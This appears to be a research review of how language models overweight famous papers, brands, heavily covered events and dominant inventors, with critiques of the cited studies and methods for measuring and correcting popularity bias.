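
Scientific citations allow a better comparison, because researchers can check a model's choice against what a human author cited in the same sentence. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) found that models cite much as humans do, but with a stronger citation bias. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) reports that the models in that study strongly favored papers that are highly cited, recent, short-titled and from prestigious venues.

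Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, confirmed that newer models are also biased toward highly cited work. They took 1,746 papers on language processing from 2025 conferences, all released after the models' training data ended, and removed each sentence that contained a citation. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap and asked them to fill it, citing as many real papers as the original sentence had. When citing for the same purpose, the models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose.

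The excess was largest when a citation supported a claim. It was much smaller when the citation marked a contrast or disagreement, and there two models chose papers slightly less cited than those the authors chose. The models also chose older papers than the authors did, but Algaba and colleagues found the opposite, a preference for recent work. The direction of the bias therefore appears more consistent across studies for citation counts than for age.

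The choice of comparison can change the result. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) reports an audit of ten models in four academic fields. The papers they cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in those fields has between 50 and 100. But the prompts asked for references that were either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational". A professor given the same prompts would also list papers with far more citations than the median, so part of the gap comes from the prompts rather than from any bias in the models.

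In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the machine-learning papers that models recommended with 50 important papers that the researchers had chosen partly for their citation counts. The models' choices were less cited on average than those 50, although the researchers state in the abstract that models favor highly cited work. Almost any list would look unbiased next to one selected for high citations. The researchers also rejected every recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations, which made the models' choices look more highly cited than they were.

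Human authors' choices are the fairest of these standards, but they are also biased. Liu and colleagues found that authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10% of cases, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. So some of the difference in fame may arise because authors cite little-known colleagues, and a model that doesn't do this isn't necessarily worse.

### References that do not exist

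Naser collected 69,557 references and could verify 40,529 of them. The medians describe only those, because an invented paper has no citation count. This exclusion matters because models invent more references where less text is available, as the earlier results on recall would suggest. About 27% of references in language processing and AI could not be verified, compared with 50% in structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls. Every model also invented more references when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones.

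Suppose a fraction $s$ of a model's attempts are at famous papers, and that it gets famous papers right with probability $v_F$ and obscure ones with probability $v_O$. The share of famous papers among its verified references is

$$\frac{s\,v_F}{s\,v_F + (1-s)\,v_O}.$$

If a model cites 50 famous and 50 obscure papers and gets 90% of the famous ones and 30% of the obscure ones right, removing the incorrect citations leaves 45 famous and 15 obscure papers. Famous papers then make up 75% of the list, even though the model originally cited equal numbers of each.

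Garbled references add to the effect. Of the references that failed Naser's main check, 58% closely resembled a real paper, and in a sample of 75 of these, 71 were real. A model that has only partly memorized a little-read paper's title may get it slightly wrong, and the paper is then left out of the medians.

However, discarding bad references cannot be the whole explanation, because then models that invent more should end up with more famous papers. The audit found nearly the reverse. GPT-5-mini invented the fewest references (11%), and its median was 1,036 citations. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the most (57%), and its median was 362. One possible reason is that some models leave out doubtful references before answering. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave about 3,300 to 3,600 references each, while the other eight models gave 6,800 or more. The references a model is most likely to get right are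 mostly to famous papers, so leaving out the rest could improve accuracy but reduce variety.

Liu and colleagues faced the same problem, since they could find real papers matching only 40 to 82% of the models' references, compared with 87% of the human authors' references. The pattern remained when they repeated the analysis on passages where every model had given references they could match, so it probably does not come from models succeeding only on well-covered topics. The repeat analysis still leaves out obscure papers that a model tried to name and got wrong.

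The selection that distorts the measurements also affects people writing papers, because an author who checks a model's suggestions and deletes those that don't exist ends up with the same tilted list. Naser recommends agreement between models as a check, having found that titles given by only one model were real 16.5% of the time, while those given by three or more were real 95.6% of the time. This check would probably tilt the list further, since papers that several models can all produce are likely to be well known.

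### When favoring the famous is reasonable

Lichtenberg and colleagues argue that recommending popular films more often is acceptable if users find them more relevant, but that it becomes a problem when the recommended films are more popular than the ones a user tends to like. By this standard, a list of blockbusters is fine for someone who watches only blockbusters.

A known brand name can carry information that a product description lacks. A company with a long record certainly has a real product, and its customers would have complained by now if that product were bad. A shopper would be sensible to choose CeraVe over nine unknown brands with identical specifications. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their measure of brand advantage reflects everything a model has learned about a brand, including customers' opinions, as well as how often its name appeared. The models in their experiment also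 usually chose a clearly better product over the known brand, which makes their behavior harder to criticize.

But a choice that is reasonable for each buyer can have a lopsided effect on a market. Suppose a known brand has a 60% chance of being the better of two products. Every buyer who wants the best odds should choose it, and if all of them follow a model that recommends it on that basis, the other product sells nothing, even though it had a 40% chance of being better. Human shoppers have varied information and habits, which leaves some room for newcomers.

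Citing a famous paper can be justified on different grounds, because readers expect a standard method to come with its standard reference, and a much-cited paper is often the right one. But a sentence that disputes a particular finding needs the paper that reported it, however obscure. The models' excess was smallest for these contrasting citations, which is somewhat reassuring, although the models also wrote fewer of them than human authors did.

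Neither the Italian audit nor the study of six models used an independent measure of quality, so popular brands might have been mentioned more because they were better, cheaper or easier to find. Monaco and colleagues propose comparing a model's recommendations with an inventory of what the market offers at a given price and specification. Without that comparison, the audits show that models favor popular brands, but not how much of that preference is unjustified.

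### Feedback into later text

Recommending something because it is famous might also make it more famous. If a model names one brand more often, more people may buy it and write about it, and later models would then learn from text that mentions it more. Lichtenberg and colleagues did not measure any change over time, but they describe a similar loop in conventional recommenders, which collect new data from users who have already followed their suggestions. Monaco and colleagues write only that generative search could contribute to such a loop.

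A simple calculation shows what the loop would need. Let $x$ be the famous brand's share of mentions in today's text and $f(x)$ its share in models' answers. If a fraction $\lambda$ of new text follows those answers and the rest keeps the old proportions, the share in the new text is

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\big(f(x) - x\big).$$

The famous brand's share of the text grows only if its share of models' answers is larger. If it had 60% of the text and 90% of the answers, and $\lambda$ were 0.1, its share of the text would rise to 63%. If models only reproduced the imbalance in their training text, naming the brand 60% of the time, its share would stay at 60%, however many people followed their advice.

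The Italian audit does not establish that $f(x)$ is larger than $x$. A brand with ten times the searches appeared in less than one more answer per hundred, and the top fifth of brands received at most about 56% of the mentions. Search volumes typically differ between brands by factors of hundreds or thousands, so that fifth probably had an even larger share of the searches. Among the brands they named, the systems may therefore have spread their mentions more evenly than the public spreads its searches. The drill lists suggest the opposite, because five brands took every place, which is more extreme than any plausible distribution of mentions in text.

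There is direct evidence that models proposed more-cited papers than human authors did for the same passages. New papers are the source of future citation counts, so if authors accepted the suggestions unchanged, citations would become more concentrated than they are now. The citation studies here did not measure how often authors accept the suggestions or test whether the resulting papers change what a later model recalls.

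The second of those effects might be small for the most famous works, since another thousand citations add little to a paper that every model can already recall. The effect is greater for a recent paper that models leave out. If authors who rely on models stop citing it, it may never get enough coverage for a model to recall it.

The loop could also run faster through web search than through training, because an article that repeats a model's advice may appear in another system's search results within days. In the Italian audit, 36% of the brand mentions the researchers checked had support only on third-party pages, so what other people publish about a brand already reaches the answers. To measure the loop, researchers would have to follow the same brands or papers over several years, recording how often models recommend them, how much people then write about them, and whether that writing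 changes the next models' answers.

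## Whether heavily covered events are overweighted

News events are a better test of importance than brands or citations, because there are usually counts of the people killed, injured or displaced. A model could overweight a heavily covered event by recalling it better than an equally harmful one, mentioning it more readily, or rating it as more important. Researchers have studied recall most thoroughly and have hardly compared models' importance ratings with measured harm.

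### Which events models remember

Li and Shi applied NameRank, the share of 36 models that can state a specific fact about a name, to 258 events from 2021 to 2023. They chose the events from Wikipedia's pages about each year to cover many regions and levels of attention. For each event, they recorded the daily views of its English Wikipedia article for a year. They then gave the models the event's name, type, place and date, and asked what they knew about it.

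Recognition rose steadily with attention. On average, 61% of models recognized the least viewed tenth of the events, which typically had about 2,400 views in the year. For the most viewed tenth, with about 3.3 million views, the average was 95%. Total views explained 39% of the variation in recognition.

A more than thousandfold increase in attention raised recognition by only 34 percentage points. Most models had some information about even the least viewed events, so if a model leaves a disaster that killed 10,000 people off a list of the year's major events, poor recall is unlikely to be the reason. But the sample included only events with an English Wikipedia article that had at least 1,000 views, and models are most likely to lack information about the events it excluded.

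Li and Shi also split attention into a peak (the most views in a single day) and an effective duration (total views divided by the peak). The peak alone explained 34% of the variation in recognition, and duration added only 4.5 percentage points. They conclude that how much attention a story gets at its peak matters more than how long the attention lasts, because most documents that name an event are written when interest is highest.

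Their figures support a weaker conclusion. By definition,

$$\log(\text{total}) = \log(\text{peak}) + \log(\text{duration}),$$

so a regression on the logarithm of total views assumes that a tenfold higher peak and a tenfold longer duration have the same effect. That regression explained 38.7% of the variation. A regression that allowed the two effects to differ also explained 38.7%, so there is no sign that raising the peak does more than extending the duration by the same proportion. Peaks probably explain more of the differences in recognition because they vary more from one event to another.

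The claim about documents is also unproven, because Li and Shi did not count mentions in any training text. As a check, they searched GDELT, a database of world news, for each event's name. Among the 118 events with matches, the amount of news coverage explained only 9% of the variation in recognition, far less than page views did. Li and Shi attribute this weak result to the search, which missed articles that described an event in other words. They may be right, but the result gives little support to the idea that the volume of text determines which events models recognize.

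Among events that received equal attention, recognition was also 13 percentage points lower for those from 2023 than for those from 2021. A tenfold drop in page views would have lowered it by about 10 points. Li and Shi suggest that the gap exists because people are still writing about the newer events and because the training data of several models ended during 2023. If the first explanation is right, a model's memory of an event depends partly on the inquiries, anniversaries and histories that follow, which may reflect the event's consequences better than the first week of news does.

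Region made little difference when events received equal attention. Li and Shi compared six groups of regions with a baseline of North America's English-speaking countries and Oceania. Recognition was 6.8 points lower than the baseline for events in South and Southeast Asia, and within 2.5 points of it for the other five groups. The 6.8-point gap is about twice its standard error, and across six comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such gap roughly one time in five.

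This comparison controls for how much attention each disaster got from readers of English Wikipedia. A flood that the Bengali press covered heavily but that drew few of those readers would count as a minor event. The result suggests that any regional gaps in how well models remember disasters arise mostly because some regions get less attention from those readers. It doesn't show that models remember disasters equally well wherever they happen.

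### Recall of events by country

Large gaps between countries do appear when researchers don't match events by the attention they received. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) used the events that Wikipedia's year pages list for 22 countries and the world as a whole, from 2015 to April 2025. A language model wrote questions based on the news reports that those pages cite, and nine other models answered them from memory. For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the countries with the lowest accuracy. When the researchers kept only events from before 2023, which the training data of all nine models should cover, nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points.

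Average accuracy for a country had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its gross domestic product but only 0.15 with its population. If models remembered events according to how many people the events affected, the correlation with population should have been higher, although an event in a large country doesn't always affect many people. Wealth probably stands in for the amount of text about a country, which the study didn't measure.

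The questions themselves reflect unequal attention. There are 4,242 about the United Kingdom, 3,228 about the United States and 248 about Nigeria. Mexico has 1,460 questions for 2018 to 2020 but only 50 for the three years before, probably because volunteer editors wrote more about the later period, not because more happened in it. (The totals for countries where English isn't the main language include each question twice, once in translation.)

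The accuracy figures for some countries are unreliable because they rest on few questions, though unequal numbers of questions don't distort accuracy directly. The Congo, for example, has just 31 English questions about events before 2023. A short list may also contain only a country's biggest events, while the long British list presumably includes many small ones. If so, the accuracy gap between countries for events of similar size is wider than the published one.

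The two studies are consistent if attention is the main link between a country and what models remember about it. They are not perfectly comparable, however, because NameRank credits any specific fact about an event, while *TiEBe* requires a particular detail from a news report.

### Which names models bring forward

Both of those tests mention the event in the question, so they cannot show what a model would bring up unprompted. The best evidence on that comes from disputed inventions, where several people have a defensible claim and a model's answer can name some and omit others. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 such disputes in twelve languages and collected about 75,900 answers. Some questions were open, such as who invented the radio, and others named two claimants and asked which one was the inventor.

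The models rarely ignored the dispute. Only 4.6% of answers gave a single inventor as settled fact. But the language of the question affected which claimants an answer named:

| Claimant | Invention | Named when asked in the claimant's associated language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
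| Philipp Reis | Telephone | 65% (German) | 51% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | 89% (Italian) | 83% |
| The Wright brothers | Airplane | 99% (English) | 98% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | 100% (English) | 100% |

Models named the dominant claimants, who also include Alexander Graham Bell and Guglielmo Marconi, in 98 to 100% of answers in any language. Bi Sheng and Meucci appeared in 79% and 83% of answers in languages other than their own. Guey and colleagues' claim that the less powerful are reliably remembered only by people who ask in their own language is therefore too strong, though it fits Popov much better.

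These rates probably understate how much language matters when a model has to supply the names itself. Only 252 of the 1,380 prompts were open questions, one per dispute in each language, and the rest already contained two of the names. Asking in a claimant's language multiplied the odds of naming that claimant by 1.8 across all prompts and by 3.0 for open questions alone. Open questions also produced more answers that treated one inventor as settled, 11.2% compared with 3.1%. Such answers were most common for insulin, at 23.6%, where the claimants are the well-known Frederick Banting and Nicolae Paulescu.

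The training objective could explain this simply, since Russian writing about the invention of the radio presumably mentions Popov more often than English writing does. Guey and colleagues could not check this in any training text. They instead controlled for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language, which barely reduced the effect of language. A single article is a poor measure of everything written about someone in a language, so the explanation remains plausible but untested. Claimants with more national honors, such as stamps and holidays, gained more when the question was in their own language, but two with no recorded honors also gained.

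Language seems to affect what models bring up much more than what they can recall. When Almeida and colleagues translated their questions into the local language, average accuracy changed by less than 3% for 10 of 16 countries, though it fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, which is spoken in Papua New Guinea. When Li and Shi asked NameRank's question in Chinese about 240 names, no group's recognition changed by more than 4 points. By contrast, the rate at which models mentioned Popov differed by 37 points between Russian and the other languages. The models had clearly learned about Popov but still left him out of about half of their answers in languages other than Russian.

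This is relevant to event A, the deadlier but less covered of the two invented events, if most of the reporting on it was local. A model might include it in a list of the year's major events when asked in the local language but not when asked in English. Guey and colleagues did not test events or lists, though, and a model can name a claimant without endorsing the claim. It is also unclear how far the dominant claimants are overweighted. Models may name the Wright brothers in every language because the brothers appear so often in training text, or because most historians give them the credit.

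### Learning newsworthiness from editors

Two studies by Alexander Spangher and other researchers trained models on journalists' decisions about what matters. *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2021) defines newsworthiness as how likely a piece of information is to appear on a major newspaper's front page. The researchers trained text classifiers on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2001 to tell front-page stories from the rest, and tested them on articles from 2001 to 2007. Given a random front-page article and a random article from the rest, the best classifier scored the front-page article higher 93% of the time.

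Much of that success came from how the articles were written. When the researchers reduced each article to the events it described, the same classifier's score fell from 93% to 76%. Another classifier gave particular weight to words such as "stunned" and "startling" in front-page stories, and to "Suffolk" and "Knicks" in the others. A simpler one gave heavy weight to "people killed", which is closer to a measure of harm. A reporter who expects a story to lead the paper probably writes it differently, so the classifiers may have learned partly to detect an editor's decision from the writing.

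The classifiers' judgments carried over to documents that no journalist had written. A journalist with experience of front-page decisions marked which of 100 state bills, 100 court opinions and 100 city council items deserved a reporter. The best classifier for each type ranked a marked document above an unmarked one 88% of the time for bills, 70% for court opinions and 79% for council items. But the training data contained only stories that the newspaper had printed. If its editors ignored a famine entirely, the classifiers had no example showing that the famine deserved coverage.

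Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023) addressed this gap in *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* by starting from what journalists could have covered. They collected about 13,000 proposals that San Francisco's Board of Supervisors considered over ten years, and used imperfect matching software to find those that the *San Francisco Chronicle* had written about, roughly one in twelve. They then trained a small version of GPT-3 to predict which proposals would get coverage from their text and the discussion at the meeting.

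The trained model ranked a covered proposal above an uncovered one 76% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4, which had no such training. GPT-4 often recognized proposals on nationally prominent subjects, such as the response to COVID-19, but missed local stories such as a scooter ban and the renaming of a street. This could happen if GPT-4 judged newsworthiness by the usual subjects of news in general, or if it could judge a story's importance but had too little information about San Francisco. Two experienced journalists from elsewhere, who lacked local knowledge, also found the task hard. They did only slightly better than the trained model on a sample with one covered proposal for every two uncovered ones.

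Both studies score a model as correct when it agrees with a newspaper. Coverage depends on a disaster's type and location as well as its death toll, so a model that matched editors perfectly would rank B above A whenever the editors did. Past coverage is the right target for a model that predicts what a newspaper will print, but it cannot show whether the model or the newspaper gives an event too much weight.

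### Giving a model the criteria

A model can work from written criteria instead of learning from past choices. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models read articles about how newsrooms use AI, pick out each use described, and rate its newsworthiness from 1 to 5. They told the models to consider timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience. Three of the researchers rated 75 of the same uses.

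The models' ratings were within one point of the average human rating 72 to 92% of the time, and matched it exactly 14 to 46% of the time. The first range is weak evidence of accuracy because the average human ratings varied little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.67 points implied by the reported errors. If they roughly followed a bell curve, a program that gave every item the average score would be within one point about 86% of the time. Every model had a larger squared error than this program would, mainly because the models' ratings were too high. The models still ranked the items somewhat sensibly, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.52.

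The three people also agreed poorly with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 to 0.29. No model could match all three closely, so the modest correlations do not show that the models understood the criteria much less well than people did.

In a week-long trial with one of the models, o3, a reporter who covers the subject rated a sample of the items it had found. The items o3 rated too high were usually too vague to report on, such as "AI-driven investigative tools". When it rated an item too low, it seemed to have undervalued real-world impact relative to technical novelty, even though the prompt listed impact as a criterion and supplied the article. Hagar and colleagues did not test the cause of this error, but it is unlikely to be how often a particular newsroom's project appeared in the training text. Perhaps writing about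 AI dwells on what is new, in which case the training text would have influenced the standard o3 applied rather than its treatment of any one name.

### News coverage in forecasts

News coverage can distort forecasts, even though they have a definite answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the news favors events that occur and rarely reports that something dull and expected did not happen. Suppose unions threaten 100 strikes and carry out 10. If reporters write one article about each of the 10 strikes and about one in ten of the other threats, there will be 10 articles about strikes that happened and 9 about strikes that didn't. Someone who counted articles would put the chance that a threatened strike happens at slightly over half, when it is 10%.

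This bias also affects tests of forecasting. Some researchers write test questions from news reports of past events, and Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set. Many were questions nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Giving a model recent news doesn't reliably improve its forecasts. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 prediction-market questions, with and without up to ten news excerpts. In finance, the excerpts raised the accuracy of all four models, and GPT-4.1 improved from 40% to 68%. In entertainment, three of the four got worse, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40%. Average accuracy across all models and subjects hardly changed, from 63.7% to 62.2%. With 25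 questions per subject, one answer changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points, so the smaller changes may be noise.

Some errors came from giving prominent reports too much weight. Asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model correctly answered no, then changed to yes after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely. Another question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic program and answered correctly. When given news excerpts, most of which were about the Mid-America Trucking Show (also MATS), it answered about the trucking show instead. In both cases the excess coverage was in the prompt, so these errors cannot show what the same imbalance would do in training.

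### Comparing judgments with harm

No published study appears to have asked models to rank disasters, wars, diseases or causes of death by importance and compared the rankings with measured harm while controlling for coverage. The closest study, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), is about forecasting. It compared English-language news about 22 countries with the number of violent events and protests in each. Coverage ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o then predicted whether conflict deaths would rise by more than 30% above their recent level, given only a country's name and a 30-day period.

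Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 test cases from the seven countries with the least coverage per event, and was right a quarter of the time. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage per event. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories rather than forecast, and interprets the pattern as an effect of training exposure, but acknowledges that the study cannot establish the cause.

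The results for individual countries suggest instead that Llama predicted escalations for countries it associated with war, however much news there was about them. Its scores imply that it also predicted an escalation in every test case for Israel, which had the most coverage per event, and for Ukraine, which had the most coverage in total. GPT-4o's lack of escalation predictions for the four countries is also less of a failure than it sounds. Two of them, Poland and Belarus, had no escalations, and there were only five among the 120 cases, so its predictions were right 96% of the time.

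A simple statistical model did better overall than either language model, but it had figures on recent deaths that the language models didn't have. Giving the language models counts of violent events from earlier months made their forecasts worse overall. This is a weakness in how they use evidence, and it doesn't show that they treated the conflict in Myanmar as less important.

A direct test would begin with pairs of real disasters of the same kind, including many in which the deadlier one got less coverage. Researchers could use a model with a public training corpus, such as OLMo, and count how often the corpus mentions each disaster. They would ask the model for both death tolls and then ask which disaster was worse. With $D$ for deaths and $M$ for mentions, the choices between disasters $i$ and $j$ could be fitted by

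$$\log\frac{\Pr(i \text{ chosen})}{\Pr(j \text{ chosen})} = a\,\log_{10}\frac{D_i}{D_j} + b\,\log_{10}\frac{M_i}{M_j}.$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly the model's choices depend on death tolls, and $b$ how strongly they depend on coverage when death tolls are equal. Event A has 100 times the deaths of B and a hundredth of the mentions, so the right-hand side is $2a - 2b$. The model would usually choose A if $a > b$ and B if $a < b$. Using the model's own estimates of the death tolls for $D$ would keep us from mistaking its factual errors for errors of judgment.

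Researchers should ask models both which disaster killed more people and which was more "major". Any clear effect of coverage on answers to the first question would be a mistake. Answers to the second could reasonably take into account homes destroyed, people displaced or governments brought down, which coverage might also reflect. Researchers should also ask for an open list, as in the proposed experiment with invented events.

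Studies of people show why nobody should assume that language models overweight heavily covered events. Huang and colleagues summarize the traditional view that people overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides, a tendency psychologists have linked to media coverage. Pachur re-examines the 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*. Biased coverage and biased judgment are separate findings, so researchers studying models would also have to measure both.

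The hardest part would be separating coverage from everything else that makes a disaster seem important. Matching pairs by region would help, but coverage also varies with economic and cultural ties. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) tested 47 characteristics of countries as possible explanations. A better approach would use differences in coverage caused by timing, as Eisensee and Strömberg did with the Olympic Games. If models ranked disasters during the Games lower than equally deadly ones from weeks with less competing news, the disasters' importance could not explain the difference. However, the Games kept only a few disasters off the news, so the test would need thousands of disasters to detect an effect.

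## Methods for separating importance from prevalence

### Measuring the distortion

Researchers can test whether exposure distorts a model's judgments by asking the model to rate events one at a time, which takes fewer prompts than comparing every pair. They ask for a rating $R$ of each event's importance, say from 0 to 100, and look up two numbers. One is a magnitude $D$ from an independent record, such as a death toll, and the other is the event's exposure $M$, ideally a count of mentions in the model's training text. They then fit

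$$R = \alpha + \beta\,\log_{10} D + \gamma\,\log_{10} M + \varepsilon.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of points an event gains when deaths rise tenfold and coverage stays the same. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the number it gains when coverage rises tenfold and deaths stay the same. If the question was about deaths, $\gamma$ should be zero, and any other value measures the distortion. Here are invented ratings for events A and B and two more:

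| Event | Deaths | Articles | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 50,000 | 46 |
| C | 10,000 | 50,000 | 70 |
| E | 100 | 500 | 30 |

The two deadlier events average 60 points and the other two average 38, a difference of 22 points for a hundredfold difference in deaths, so $\beta$ is 11. The two heavily covered events average 58 and the others 40, so $\gamma$ is 9. This model rates A above B, so testing only that pair would not reveal the effect of coverage. But a tenfold increase in coverage raises its ratings as much as a 6.6-fold increase in deaths does ($10^{9/11}$). Without the effect of coverage, A would lead B by 22 points instead of 4.

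Among real events, unlike those in the square, deadlier ones tend to get more coverage, so the regression must include deaths. A researcher who had only events C and E and left deaths out would attribute 20 points to each tenfold increase in coverage.

Errors in measuring exposure usually make $\gamma$ look too small. Li and Shi point out that readers' attention can split between related Wikipedia articles, such as those on the killing of Tyre Nichols and on the protests that followed, and that this noise pulls the estimated effect of attention toward zero. Errors in the magnitudes can make $\gamma$ look too large. If the recorded death tolls are rough and deadlier events get more coverage, the estimated effect of coverage will include some of the effect of deaths.

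The result also depends on how magnitude is measured. Suppose both the model and newspapers give weight to the number of people who lost their homes. A regression that includes only deaths would then find a positive $\gamma$ even if the model ignored coverage. Researchers can add displacement and economic damage to the regression, and if $\gamma$ stays about the same, that is better evidence of a distortion.

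### Changing the name and keeping the facts

A regression can adjust only for what researchers have measured, but in an experiment they can keep the whole description fixed and change only the name.

In the skincare trials by Chu and Hou, models always chose a real brand over identical invented ones. Chu and Hou estimated that an invented brand needs an average rating 0.075 stars higher, 1.6 times as many reviews, or a price 7.3% lower for models to choose it half the time. These figures are interpolated between identical products and the smallest advantage tested, and they average over models that differed widely. The advantage needed also depends on the real brand. With the smallest advantage in rating, an invented brand beat Duracell batteries 67.3% of the time but Anker cables only 43.4% of the time.

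Academic papers suit this method because the author's name can be changed without changing the text. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) had language models rate 330 papers from 110 journals, each under 20 author names, half of them prominent economists and half randomly generated. The models also rated each paper under six institutional affiliations and once with no author information, for 8,910 ratings in all. *Prestige over merit* (2025) randomized the listed authors on papers in the physical, biological and social sciences. Papers attributed to less prestigious institutions got lower quality scores in every field.

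In that audit, revealing the authors also cut recommendations to reject by about a quarter of the average rate. A paper without authors may therefore be a poor neutral baseline, because comparing it with one under a prestigious name combines the benefit of prestige with any penalty for anonymity. As with brands, substituting names also measures the effect of everything a name conveys, including a reputation for quality, not just familiarity. To isolate familiarity, researchers would need names of equal standing that appear with different frequency in the training text.

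Swapping names works less well for real events. If a prompt attached the name of a famous hurricane to a flood that killed 100 people, a model might detect the error. A *blind description* avoids this by giving the true facts without the name. Researchers could ask a model to rate the importance of "an earthquake that killed 10,000 people and left 200,000 homeless", ask again with the name included, and treat the difference as the effect of the name.

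Removing names can also remove useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, using transcripts of companies' calls with investors. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the chance of a credit downgrade in the next twelve months. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the outcomes, but its estimates were still better with the original transcripts than with anonymized ones. For example, without the company's name, a plan to lay off 10,000 people could suggest trouble at a failing retailer or discipline at a profitable technology company.

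Wu and colleagues attribute about 41% of the loss to missing or different evidence and the rest to the model reading the same passage differently. Keeping numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered more of the lost information than keeping place names did. So a blind description of a disaster should at least keep its figures, and researchers shouldn't assume the whole difference between blind and named ratings is bias.

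A model may also recognize an event without its name. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) removed company names from headlines but noted that other details can be just as revealing. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), earlier work found that neither masking nor instructions stopped models from recalling economic figures they had memorized. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) instead proposes replacing identifying details with similar ones from another text. A researcher could, for example, move a disaster to a comparable country, though the model might then judge the new country's needs. A simpler check is to ask the model to guess each event, then exclude the descriptions it identifies.

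### Dividing out a popularity prior

These tests measure a preference for familiar names. To correct it, researchers can start from the formula in which a model's probability for an option is proportional to a popularity prior $\pi_i$ times the evidence $\phi_i$. Anyone who can estimate the prior can divide by it:

$$\phi_i \propto \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The logarithm of such a ratio is an old measure in language processing called *pointwise mutual information*,

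$$\mathrm{pmi}(i;x) = \log\frac{p(i \mid x)}{p(i)},$$

which shows how much more likely answer $i$ becomes when the question $x$ is present. Researchers have corrected language models in this way since at least 2020, when the developers of GPT-3 divided each answer's probability on some tests by its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:". A version from 2021 estimates the prior with a *content-free prompt*, which keeps the format of the question but replaces its substance with something like "N/A".

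Suppose we ask a model which of two events, A or B, killed more people, and it gives B a probability of 0.6 and A 0.4. With the content-free prompt, it gives B 0.75 and A 0.25. Dividing the first probabilities by the second gives 0.8 for B and 1.6 for A. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become one third for B and two thirds for A, so the corrected answer is A.

Dividing an option's score by its estimated prior assumes that familiarity has the same effect with and without the question, which may not be true. The correction is also unstable for obscure options. If the true prior for a little-known event is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, the event's corrected score is twice what it should be. If the question is which event most people have heard of, familiarity is good evidence, and dividing by it makes the answer worse.

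Abdallah and colleagues try to avoid this overcorrection with PopDebias, which adjusts the strength of the correction for each multiple-choice question. Its three steps use the model's probability $p_i$ for each option and the option's fame $F_i$, measured by Wikipedia page views.

1. It estimates a bias strength $b$. On a small set of questions with known answers, by default 10% of the data, a regression learns to predict how much more famous the model's choice is than the right answer. Its inputs include the model's confidence, the fame of its choice and how much the options vary in fame. Without a regression, a simpler formula sets $b$.
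2. It multiplies each $p_i$ by the weight $w_i = 1 - b\,F_i/F_{\max}$, where $F_{\max}$ is the fame of the best-known option, and rescales the results to add up to one.
3. It moves all the probabilities toward equality, to make the model less overconfident.

The paper works through an example in which the third option is right and $b$, set by the simpler formula, is 0.732:

| Option | Fame | Model's probability | Weight | Rescaled probability |
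|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.270 |
| 3 (right) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.298 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.211 |

The choice moves from the most famous option to the least famous one, which is correct. The last step lowers the winner's probability to 0.284 but can't change the order. (The paper sets one factor in that step to 1, while its own formula gives about 0.05, so the result should be 0.297.)

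The calculation does not depend on which option is right. If option 1 had been the answer, the same correction would have turned a correct choice into a mistake. Oddly, the correction from the simpler formula also tends to be strongest when the options differ least in fame, because about nine tenths of $b$ here comes from a term that grows as their fame becomes more similar.

The gains are large. Averaged over 22 models and four sets of questions, accuracy changed as follows:

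| Version of the questions | Before | After | Gain in points | Is the right answer the least famous by design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular trap | 43.8% | 75.8% | 31.9 | Yes |
| Gradient | 42.4% | 64.5% | 22.1 | Yes |
| Direct contest | 40.1% | 55.9% | 15.7 | No |
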